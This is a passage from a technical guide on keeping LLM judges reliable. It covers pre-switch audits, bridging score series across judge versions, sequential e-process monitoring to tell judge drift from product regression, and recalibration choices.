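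The test was narrow, since the researchers had removed evaluative statements and the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. An expert's notes on the important flaws might bring the versions closer together. Model-written lists of defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect.

The versions' written justifications suggest that they often assess the same text differently. Another model compared the justifications for proposals whose score changed by at least a point between versions. It judged the two justifications to be the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked that model's comparisons against human readings, so these shares are rough.

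Converting old scores into new ones with a single map worked for some averages but not for individual proposals. When Zhang and Yang fitted a line to 80 random proposals, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's. Even a line fitted to the whole pool barely reduced the spread of the individual differences, from a standard deviation of 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. For Gemma, all five maps they fitted on 40 anchors predicted the new scores worse than the unconverted old scores did.

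The Gemma result is stronger evidence of reordering than the Qwen one. When the researchers measured each proposal's version gap twice, the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of the variation in Qwen's gaps was therefore noise between runs, which no map could have predicted.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before the new judge scores anything important. The checks run in a fixed order, because calibrating a judge that has lost its resolution is pointless.

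1. Choose about 48 anchors from the task the judge will score, including some that are clearly good and some that are clearly bad.
2. Score each anchor at least twice with each judge, using the same prompt. With 48 anchors, this takes 192 calls.
3. Check resolution. *Withhold* the new judge if more than half its scores are identical, or if the separation between good and bad anchors is below 0.30.
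4. Check order. If the rank correlation between the two judges is lower than each judge's correlation with itself, *rescore* the items that matter with the new judge, or keep the old one.
5. Check origin. If the judges disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors, *calibrate* on the anchors.

The first threshold suits judges that give numerical grades. A pass-or-fail judge always gives one of its two verdicts at least half the time, so a team should check that judge's Youden's J instead. The team should also count outputs that its software can't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a debate experiment in which the software recorded a preference for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. Under such a rule, a new judge that only formats its verdicts differently would appear to have changed its preferences.

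Zhang and Yang then tested the thresholds on two models not used to set them, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model scored the 48 anchors three times. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and its separation was still high at 3.11. The two models disagreed on whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors. Under the thresholds, these results meant that GPT-5.5 should be calibrated. On 220 other proposals, the models disagreed on 33% of decisions, and an isotonic map fitted on the anchors cut this to 19%. The map could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30% because it preserved their order.

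However, this test used only the separation and disagreement thresholds. The rank correlation between the two GPT models on the anchors was 0.85, lower than either model's correlation with itself (0.89 and 0.92), so step 4 would have required the team to rescore. Step 4 would also have stopped all three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as suitable for calibration. As written, the rule applies to any drop in correlation, however small. A team can instead decide in advance how large a drop would affect its decisions and check that the observed drop is larger than sampling error.

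The other thresholds also have weaknesses. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and formalised them after seeing data from the open-weight pairs. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit that the check caught the collapse in only 51% of resampled anchor sets, although the share of identical scores showed it clearly. The GPT disagreement of 12.5% was 6 of 48 anchors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 25%. Zhang and Yang advise checking a larger pool when a result falls near a threshold.

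An audit's results also apply only to the task it used. Qwen's shift towards leniency, for example, almost disappeared on code review. The direction of one upgrade doesn't predict the direction of another either. Switching from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model made scores 0.42 standard deviations more lenient on the same anchors that GPT-5.5 had scored more strictly. Switching to another family is usually more disruptive than upgrading within one. Across twelve switches between families, the median rank correlation was 0.30, and between 40% and 77% of the top-30% selection changed.

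### Does a newer model judge better?

Yang, Hou and Yang compared eight judges with human labels on four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models of increasing size, and four were successive releases from MiniMax. The researchers made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, and the only gains that remained significant after correction for multiple tests came from replacing Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model with its 4-billion one. That change raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky benchmark. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before, and the accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points. The latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

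A new judge can be as accurate as the old one and still need a different correction. Suppose the old judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, while the new one has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. Both are 80% accurate on a set in which half the answers are good. The new judge passes 40% of the answers, and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives an estimated share of good answers of (0.40 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.17, when the true share is 0.50.

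A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how well it judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers' preferences match the benchmark's labels about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. The order of the models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best model and the researchers, about 17 points, is larger than the margin of error.

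Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 matched 48% of the labels at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. Changing the effort setting can therefore amount to replacing the judge, and the team should audit the change as it would audit a new judge.

Newer models do better at some related work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and human experts used computing power when designing a series of experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. But designing experiments is a different skill from predicting which proposals experts will prefer, so a team choosing a judge has to test the candidates on its own labelled answers.

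### Retraining a judge of one's own

Some teams train a small model to be their judge and must then decide whether to retrain it when the systems under test improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. One set of answer pairs came from older models, which solved 17 to 26% of a collection of hard mathematics problems, and the other came from newer models, which solved 42 to 50%.

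Every judge trained on the older models' answers was less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The match between training and test answers must matter, because nearly all the judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older ones. The newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

The retrained judges were still usable on old answers. Some were slightly less accurate there than the judges they replaced, and others were more accurate, depending on the training method. A team can therefore use a retrained judge to rescore its old answers. Singh and colleagues also continued training the old judge on new answers instead of starting again. For two of three models, this made the judge more accurate on old answers than training on new answers alone.

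Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not been trained on, even though those questions came from the same collection. A team should therefore fit its calibration map on questions it did not use to train the judge, or the map will overstate the judge's accuracy on new questions. These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, so a retrained judge needs a new map even if it is just as accurate on old answers.

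### Bridging the old and new scores

A team can connect the two series of scores by running both judges on the same answers for a time. Suppose the old judge's average was 0.72 in May. In June, both judges score the same 200 answers, and the old judge averages 0.74 while the new one averages 0.66. The old judge's average has risen by 0.02, and the new judge scores these answers 0.08 lower than the old one. A chart that joined May's 0.72 to June's 0.66 would combine these two differences into a decline of 0.06.

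The bridge is the average difference on the shared answers:

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_{\text{new}}(x_i) - s_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big].$$

Having both judges score the same answers makes the estimate of how their scores differ more precise, because variation in quality between answers cancels out. If the differences between the two judges' scores on each answer have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error with 200 answers is ±0.02. If each judge scored its own sample of 200, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin would be ±0.05.

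Shifting the whole history by −0.08 is right only if the new judge scores every kind of answer lower by the same amount. Suppose it scores long answers 0.09 lower than the old judge did and short ones 0.04 lower. In June, 80% of the answers were long, so the average difference was −0.08. For an earlier chatbot version with only 20% long answers, the right shift is −0.05, so applying the June shift would make that version's score 0.03 too low.

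The team can avoid this error by rescoring stored answers from each past version, as Ai2 did with its leaderboard. Rescoring 200 answers from each of twelve versions takes 2,400 calls, which would cost less than $4 at the price of the strong judge in Li's experiments. The team must have saved the answers, the questions and any other material the judge needs. If it also wants an overlap, it must run the old judge before the provider withdraws it.

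If the team reports calibrated levels instead of raw scores, each judge needs its own map, and both maps should estimate the same human acceptance rate. On any one set of answers, accurate maps must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{old}}(S_{\text{old}})] = \mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f_{\text{new}}(S_{\text{new}})].$$

The team can check the two judges' maps against each other without new labels. If the old judge and its map give an acceptance rate of 71%, and the new judge and its map give 64% on the same answers, at least one map is wrong, unless sampling error explains the difference. Labelling some of those answers will show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that both maps are right, because the team probably fitted them on the same labelled answers, and a change in the chatbot can make both wrong in the same direction.

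Rescoring everything can be expensive when the judge has to read long records of an agent's work. Using the two Qwen versions, Zhang and Yang simulated rescoring only some proposals and converting the old scores for the rest. With 80 to 150 new calls, the resulting top 30% included 90 to 94% of the proposals that a full rescore selected. A simpler isotonic conversion matched less of that selection but chose proposals that the human reviewers had rated higher, so closer agreement with the new judge did not mean better proposals.

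If neither the old answers nor the old judge is available, the team should start a new series and mark the break on its charts, because it can't use the remaining data to distinguish a change in the chatbot from a change in the judge.

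## Monitoring a running judge and locating the source of drift

A team that runs a judge on every answer usually plots the average score on a dashboard. Suppose the chatbot's average falls from 0.74 to 0.68 in a week when the team changed nothing. The answers may be worse, perhaps because the chatbot can no longer find the returns policy. Or the judge's provider may have updated the model without notice, and it now scores the same answers lower. If the team picks the wrong cause, it may roll back a working chatbot or leave customers with bad answers.

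Updates can also push scores up. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of judges that grade essays and found shifts in both directions, even within one provider's models. The largest shift was two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. A harsher judge lowers scores even when quality hasn't changed, and a more lenient one can hide a real drop in quality.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

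Since only a change in the judge can move the anchors' scores, the simplest check is to test whether the gap between those scores and the human labels has changed. If the judge is stable, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. A dashboard repeats the test whenever a new score arrives, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%.

In 1974, Klim McPherson showed that testing accumulating trial data ten times raises a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Testing ten separate samples would raise it to 40%. The increase is smaller for accumulating data because each test shares most of its data with the one before.

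A team that keeps checking for a significant result will eventually get a false alarm. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) studied dashboards for website experiments, where users often stop as soon as a result becomes significant. In the long run, this practice has a false-alarm rate of 100%, because checks made far apart are almost independent. The first 100 observations are only 1% of the first 10,000, so a test at 10,000 is nearly a new chance for a false alarm.

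Li ran a rolling test on judges, comparing the latest anchor scores with the baseline after every new score. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of stable streams in one dataset and 67% in another. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change.

### Betting that the judge has changed

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that a team can check after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like a bet. Suppose a judge passes half the anchors when stable, and a gambler with £1 suspects that it has become harsher. Before the judge rescores each anchor, the gambler bets 20% of the money at even odds that the anchor will fail. A fail multiplies the money by 1.2 and a pass by 0.8. After two fails, a pass and another fail, the gambler has 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.2 = £1.38.

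If the judge is stable, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. Now suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching £20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average when the gambler can't go into debt, so the expected final sum is at most £1. If the chance of reaching £20 is $p$, those wins alone contribute $20p$ to the expected sum, so $p$ can't exceed 1/20. The same argument works for any false-alarm budget $\alpha$:

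$$\Pr\left(\text{the money ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \leq \alpha.$$

This is Ville's inequality. It suits a dashboard because the limit covers every look the team will take. The gambler may change the stake as the game goes on, but must fix each stake before seeing the next result. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-process by the property used here: if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop.

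If the judge now fails 60% of the anchors, the money tends to grow. Its logarithm rises by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020 per anchor, so reaching £20 takes about 150 anchors. Ramdas and Wang simulated this bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with an extra rule to stop if the money fell to £0.05. The bet needed 139 flips on average, while an ordinary test with error rates of 5% needs 280 flips, fixed in advance, so checking continuously can save data. But a stake of 20% is ideal for a 60% coin, and a gambler rarely knows how large the change is. With a 55% coin, the same bet took 235 flips on average and detected the bias only about half the time.

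*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary p-values with a method built for continuous checking, using simulated surveys with no real effect. With a check after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, the false alarm rate was far above 5% for ordinary p-values but stayed below 5% for the other method.

### Li's method

Li's method runs two sets of bets at once, one on the product and one on the judge. With the main settings, it works as follows.

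1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 answers with human labels as anchors, and record the average gap between the strong judge's scores and the labels.
2. Run a cheap judge on every new answer.
3. Run the strong judge on a random 30% of new answers, use its scores to correct the cheap judge's, and bet that quality has fallen.
4. After every fifth new answer, have the strong judge rescore one anchor drawn at random, and bet that the gap has changed.
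5. If only the anchor bets raise an alarm, blame the judge.
6. If the product bets raise an alarm, wait for a set number of further answers, called the *guard window*. Blame the judge if the anchor bets have also raised an alarm by the end of it. Otherwise, blame the product.

The product bets treat the strong judge's scores as the truth and use prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of strong-judge calls. They run separately for each combination of topic and rubric (a scoring criterion such as helpfulness). An alarm means the average in one combination has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline. Pooling the topics would hide local problems. A 0.24 drop in quality on one of six equally common topics lowers the overall average by only 0.04, which is within the tolerance. In Li's tests, pooled bets missed a mild single-topic regression in every run, while separate bets with the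 same 30% sample caught it in almost three-quarters of runs.

### How many anchors an alarm takes

For the anchor bets, Li rescales the gap so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{\text{judge score} - \text{human label} + 1}{2}.$$

If $g_0$ is the average at the start, a bet of size $\lambda$ that the judge has become harsher multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

after each rescored anchor. A bet that it has become more lenient uses $g - g_0$ instead.

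Suppose the judge scores five rubrics and the team accepts a 10% chance of ever getting a false alarm from the anchors. Five rubrics and two directions make ten bets. Splitting the 10% equally gives each bet a 1% chance of a false alarm, so its threshold is 1/0.01 = 100.

Now the judge becomes harsher by 0.10 on one rubric, which lowers the rescaled gap by 0.05. Suppose the gap's standard deviation is 0.1 and the bet size is 1. The average multiplier is 1.05, but gains and losses compound, so variation slows the growth. The logarithm of the money rises by about

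$$0.05 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.05^2 + 0.1^2\right) = 0.044$$

per anchor. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the alarm takes about 4.6/0.044 = 105 rescored anchors. At one anchor for every five new answers, that is 525 answers.

Detecting a change half as large would take about 235 anchors, or 1,170 answers. Cutting the false-alarm budget from 10% to 1% raises the threshold to 1,000 but the number of anchors only to about 160. A tenfold cut in the false-alarm budget therefore adds fewer anchors than halving the size of the change to be detected.

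Detection also depends on the size of the bet. A bet of 2 would detect the 0.10 change after about 60 anchors, but it would make no progress toward detecting a change of 0.02, because the losses from random variation would cancel the gains. Li sets each bet from the average and spread of the earlier gaps.

### What the guarantees cover

If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the anchor bets ever raise an alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs. The same limit applies to the chance that Li's rule attributes a regression in the product alone to the judge. If nothing has changed, the chance of any alarm is at most 20%, because the product bets have their own 10% limit on false alarms.

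The opposite mistake has no such limit. Li's conclusion describes a guarantee that the method rarely blames the product for a change in the judge, but the proofs don't establish one. They show only when the mistake happens:

$$\text{time of product alarm} + \text{guard window} < \text{time of anchor alarm}.$$

A harsher judge lowers the scores of both new answers and anchors, so both sets of bets start to win. In the worked example, the anchor alarm comes after 525 answers. If the product alarm comes after 300, a guard window of 50 ends at answer 350, before the anchor alarm, and the team wrongly blames the product. With a guard window of 300, the team waits until answer 600, sees the anchor alarm, and correctly blames the judge. The longer window delays the diagnosis when the product is at fault, but it doesn't raise the 10% limit on wrongly blaming the judge.

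That limit also depends on an exact baseline. Li's experiments replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always reproduces its baseline. A live judge's scores vary somewhat from run to run. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average from one pass through 200 anchors will typically be off by 0.007, and a monitor that runs long enough will eventually flag this error as a change. A team can reduce the risk by averaging several baseline passes and allowing a small tolerance, as the product bets do.

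### Two datasets and two real changes

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people rated on five rubrics, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries rated on four. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, and any change happened after the first 300.

For the first change, Li switched the judge to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by at most 0.07 on any rubric. For the second, Li kept the model but told it to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.15 on most HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the TL;DR rubrics. All delays in the table are medians, counted from the change.

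| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version: judge change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| New version: delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt: judge blamed, guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| Stricter prompt: judge blamed, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Stricter prompt: delay | 370 items | 205 items |
| False alarms on stable streams, anchor bets | 3% | 3% |
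| False alarms on stable streams, rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The result for the new version shows that the anchors can reveal a small change, but it hardly tests whether the method identifies the right cause. The product bets detect only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger them. The perfect score on HelpSteer2 also seems partly due to luck. In a separate comparison, Li reports a detection rate of 97%, which is consistent with two of the 60 alarms having come before the change.

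The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers the scores that the product bets depend on. Attribution was more reliable on TL;DR, where the shift was larger and the anchor alarm came sooner. But in half of the 120 runs, the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. In the 60 runs where only the judge changed, the method with the longer guard window attributed the drift to the judge in 57 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 60 on TL;DR.

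Li also tried a classical alternative, the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. After tuning on 60 stable streams, the test gave few false alarms but detected the new version in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

The method failed with too few anchors. Li cut the anchor set to 50 and rescored one anchor for every 20 items instead of every five. The method then detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with a guard window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The lower frequency was probably the main cause. At one in 20, the judge rescored only 45 anchors in the 900 items after the change, less than half the number needed in the worked example.

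Improving the product monitor can make attribution less accurate. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt, one anchor in five and a guard window of 50, 7% of judge changes were wrongly attributed to the product when the strong judge scored 10% of new items, and 33% when it scored 30%. The extra scores triggered the false product alarm sooner, but the anchors didn't detect the judge change any faster. A team should therefore choose the product monitor first, then rescore anchors often enough to detect judge changes about as quickly, and use the guard window to cover any remaining delay.

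### Costs and missed regressions

At Li's prices, a call to the cheap judge costs $0.000195 and a call to the strong one costs $0.00156. Running the strong judge on a million answers would cost $1,560. Li's main settings would cost about 64% of that, or $1,000, including about $310 for the anchors.

The saving means that the method misses some regressions. With these settings, it correctly reported a drop in the helpfulness of creative-writing answers in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, missed the drop in 17, and attributed it to the judge in two. On TL;DR, it correctly reported a similar drop in 56 of 60 runs. The next table shows how sampling affected the HelpSteer2 results for the product bets alone, excluding the cost of anchors. With a rising sample, the strong judge scores a larger share of answers as evidence of a problem builds up.

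| Share scored by the strong judge | Cost (strong judge on everything = 1) | Regressions missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, rising | 0.21 | 95% | 750 items |
| 10%, rising | 0.28 | 53% | 706 items |
| 20%, fixed | 0.33 | 50% | about 660 items |
| 30%, fixed | 0.43 | 28% | about 585 items |
| Everything | 1.00 | 2% | 327 items |

Some regressions were almost undetectable at any of the cheaper settings. When Li repeated the experiment for other combinations of topic and rubric, the main settings detected no regressions in mathematics and almost none in complexity or verbosity. The cheap judge's verbosity scores correlated at only 0.23 with the strong judge's, compared with 0.81 for helpfulness, so they added little information. The absence of alerts is therefore weak evidence that the product has not regressed.

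At these prices, a team with modest traffic should consider running the strong judge on everything. Sampling would save very little money and miss far more regressions. With full coverage, the team would need a longer guard window or more frequent anchors, because a change in the judge would set off the product alarm sooner.

### Monitors that run for months

Li changed the judge after only 60 rescored anchors, but a real judge may be stable for months, and an e-process can lose money in the meantime. With the bet size of 1 from the worked example, the money shrinks by about 0.5% per anchor, so £1 becomes less than a penny after 1,000 anchors. Once the judge changes, winning the £1 back takes about 115 anchors, and the alarm comes after about 220 anchors instead of 105. Li's bets lose less because they stay small while the judge is stable. But if they depend on the whole history of gaps,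 they will also grow slowly after a change.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet with £1 at every observation and adding up the money from all of them. Past losses no longer matter, because some bet always starts close to the change. In the basic version, if $L_n$ is the multiplier from observation $n$, the total is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

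The guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm may become certain in the long run, but if the team waits for the total to reach 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. With ten bets, the threshold for each must be ten times higher, at 10,000. The change in the worked example then takes about 210 anchors to detect, however long the judge was stable before. Shin and colleagues also describe a version with smaller starting stakes that still limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. Its detection delay grows slowly with the time before the change.

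### Changes that the anchors miss

If the judge and the product change together, Li's rule attributes the drift to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy. A real regression can therefore go unnoticed until the team has set a new baseline and restarted the product bets.

If the anchor labels are outdated, the anchor bets raise no alarm when reviewers become stricter, but they do raise one if the team then rewrites the judge's prompt to match the reviewers' new standard.

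The anchor bets also pool all topics, so they can miss a change that affects only a few. If refund answers make up a tenth of the anchors and the judge becomes harsher by 0.10 on those alone, the average rescaled gap moves by only 0.005. Even with the best bet size, an alarm then takes about 3,800 rescored anchors, or 19,000 new answers. A separate bet on the refund anchors would need only about 120 of them, even with the threshold doubled to allow for the extra bets. Drawing that many at the normal rate still takes 6,000 new answers, so a team that worries about refunds should rescore those anchors more often. If the anchor set contains no refund answers, the bets can't detect the change.

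A judge's agreement with people can decline even when neither the judge nor the anchors change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift": the judge stays fixed, but the kinds of conversation or the company's policy change. Li's method can't recognise this drift. When the chatbot began to write longer answers, for example, the product scores would have risen and the anchor scores would have stayed the same, so neither set of bets would have raised an alarm.

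Li's verdict of "system" also doesn't identify where in the product the drift occurred. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where a deployed system can drift, any of which could be behind the verdict, including the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules for refusing requests.

### Monitoring with fresh human labels

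With fresh labels, a monitor doesn't need to trust the judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks a product's average error rate since monitoring began. At each step in the experiments, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. Another model supplied provisional labels, and the monitor combined the labeled and unlabeled answers using prediction-powered inference. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance.

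The limit on false alarms holds however bad the provisional labels are. If the model that supplies them changes, the monitor becomes slower or faster but doesn't report the change as a change in the product. Li's method needs human labels only once, for the anchors, but it requires checking whether the judge can still be trusted. The method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need this check, but it requires a new true label at every step and can't detect whether the judge has changed.

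The provisional labels sped up detection only modestly. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model that answered test questions, and gave it harder ones from step 200. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied better provisional labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower tolerance for false alarms would have delayed every alarm.

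An error rate averaged over all steps since the start reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the rise comes after 200 steps, the average crosses the limit about 67 steps later. If it comes after 1,000 steps, the crossing takes about 333 steps, and the alarm comes later still.

A chatbot team can combine the two ideas by betting on the residuals from a small, steady stream of human labels. If $r$ is the residual for a newly labelled answer, a bet that the map has become too generous multiplies the money by $1 - \lambda r$. For the new chatbot's answers that score 0.8, the average residual is −0.15. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, a two-sided monitor with a 5% false-alarm budget needs about 90 labels to detect this shift with the best bet size $\lambda$. A single transport test with 80% power needs about the same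 number, but the team can check the bet after every label.

With both anchors and fresh labels, the team can narrow down the cause.

| Gap on the anchors | Average residual on fresh labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Zero | If scores fell, the product is worse or the questions are harder |
| Unchanged | Not zero | The judge misjudges new kinds of answer, or reviewers have changed their standard |
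| Changed | Not zero | The judge changed, perhaps along with something else |
| Changed | Zero | The judge changed on cases that are now rare, or two errors cancel |

If the anchor gap is unchanged but the residual isn't zero, having reviewers relabel some hidden old anchors can show whether their standard has changed.

If the anchor gap has changed, the current judge can rescore older answers, as after a planned upgrade. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the answers that used to average 0.74 average 0.69 when rescored. The change in the judge then accounts for 0.05 of the drop from 0.74 to 0.68, and the remaining 0.01 comes from the answers or the questions.

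## Deciding when and how to recalibrate

After a failed transport test or a drift alarm, the team has to choose a response, which can range from changing one number to abandoning the judge. The smallest repair that fixes the fault is usually the best, because larger repairs use more labels and can introduce new errors.

### Five possible responses

| Response | When it is appropriate | What it needs |
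|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | The map is off by a similar amount at every score, or the team only needs an average | A random sample of current labels |
| Refit the map | The judge still separates good answers from bad, but the error varies with the score or the kind of answer | More labels, spread across the scores, plus others for testing |
| Revise the judge's prompt | The judge misreads a criterion, or the criterion is unclear | Labels to choose the prompt, fit a new map and test it |
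| Change the judge | The judge performs badly even with a clear prompt | The same as for a new prompt |
| Return to human labels | No available judge saves enough labels, or the team needs a figure before it can repair the judge | A random sample of current answers |

If the reviewers' standard has changed, the team has to relabel the affected answers before it tries any of these.

A calibration map can change what a score means, but it can't separate answers that have the same score and the same values for any other inputs to the map. If the judge gives 0.8 both to answers with the right refund deadline and to answers with the wrong one, a map based on the score alone treats them alike. To separate them, the team has to revise the judge's prompt, perhaps by adding the returns policy.

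Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposes a warning sign for this. The method fits a line, human score ≈ $\alpha + \beta \times$ judge score, and estimates the uncertainty in the slope. If there is more than a 5% chance that $\beta$ is below 0.3, the team should investigate the prompt instead of continuing to correct the scores. But the slope also depends on how widely the scores spread:

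$$\beta = \text{correlation} \times \frac{\text{SD of human scores}}{\text{SD of judge scores}}.$$

If the judge's scores are four times as spread out as the human ones, $\beta$ is 0.25 even when the two agree perfectly on the order. A team should therefore check the correlation before attributing a low $\beta$ to the prompt.

### A new prompt needs a new map

Improving a judge's prompt can make its reported scores less accurate if the old calibration map is still applied. Suppose the old judge was lenient, so its map turned 0.8 into 0.70 and 0.7 into 0.55. The team tells the judge to be stricter, and answers that used to score 0.8 now score 0.7. People still accept 70% of these answers, so the raw score is now right. But the old map lowers it to 0.55 to correct for leniency that is no longer there.

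As with a new judge, the team can rescore its labelled answers and refit the map. But it can't use the same labels to certify the refitted map, because an isotonic map's residuals always average zero on the labels used to fit it.

Choosing a prompt causes a similar problem. Suppose a team compares 13 equally good prompts, and each error estimate has independent noise with a standard error of 0.05. The winner will look about 0.08 better than it is, because the team has picked the luckiest estimate. Testing all the prompts on the same answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

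A team therefore needs separate labels for choosing the prompt, fitting the map and testing the result. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly notes that adding a judge to a panel can provide more information, but it also uses up labels for fitting and validation.

*Cross-fitting* makes better use of a small set of labels. The team divides its labels into five parts, fits the map on four and computes residuals on the fifth, then repeats this until it has residuals for every part. This way, the team never tests a map on labels it used to fit that map. But if the team also used these labels to choose the prompt, it would have to repeat that choice in each round too.

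Test labels also become less reliable as a check when a team reuses them. If two maps fail on a set of 100 labels and the team keeps adjusting until a third passes, it has in effect fitted the third map to that set. A team that labels answers every week can avoid this by testing each map on labels that arrive after the map is final.

### Schedules, triggers and known changes

The easiest time to recalibrate is at a known change, such as a new chatbot version, a new judge or new guidelines. The team can label some answers before the release and hold back its claim about the quality level until the calibration map passes its check.

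Users' questions can also change without notice. A fixed schedule makes costs predictable, but if updates are monthly, a sudden change can distort the figures for up to a month. Refitting whenever the error passes a threshold can respond sooner, but it may also react to noise. Suppose a team labels 50 answers a week, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a weekly average more than 0.05 from zero triggers a refit. The standard error is 0.035, so even a perfect map would trigger a refit in about 16% of weeks, or eight times a year. Refitting on those 50 labels alone would replace the perfect map with a noisy one. A monitor built for repeated checks, such as an e-process, avoids most of these false alarms.

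*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label about 300 explanations each week, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. If the judge's agreement with people falls outside the range expected from human disagreement, the team retunes the scoring rubric. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to roll back.

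The judge stayed within the range throughout a large online experiment, so the team never had to retune it. The experiment showed that the routine is workable, but it did not test whether retuning would fix a judge that had drifted. The range widens when people disagree more, which avoids penalising the judge for hard cases but makes real drift harder to detect.

### PromptOps: revising the prompt again and again

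In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated prompt revision on 600 German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each run presented 500 conversation turns in order, and the researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the human one. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 26B, a model with downloadable weights.

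The researchers tried five ways to revise a prompt:

- GEPA has a language model reflect on the judge's past results and propose new wording, and keeps several promising versions.
- SIMBA adds rules or worked examples based on earlier cases.
- Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write 12 new scoring rubrics, then keeps the best of those and the current one.
- Two further methods choose worked examples for the prompt, one by simulated annealing and the other by a statistical search called TPE.

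They ran these methods at several sizes and in combination, for 23 configurations in all. By default, updates came after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

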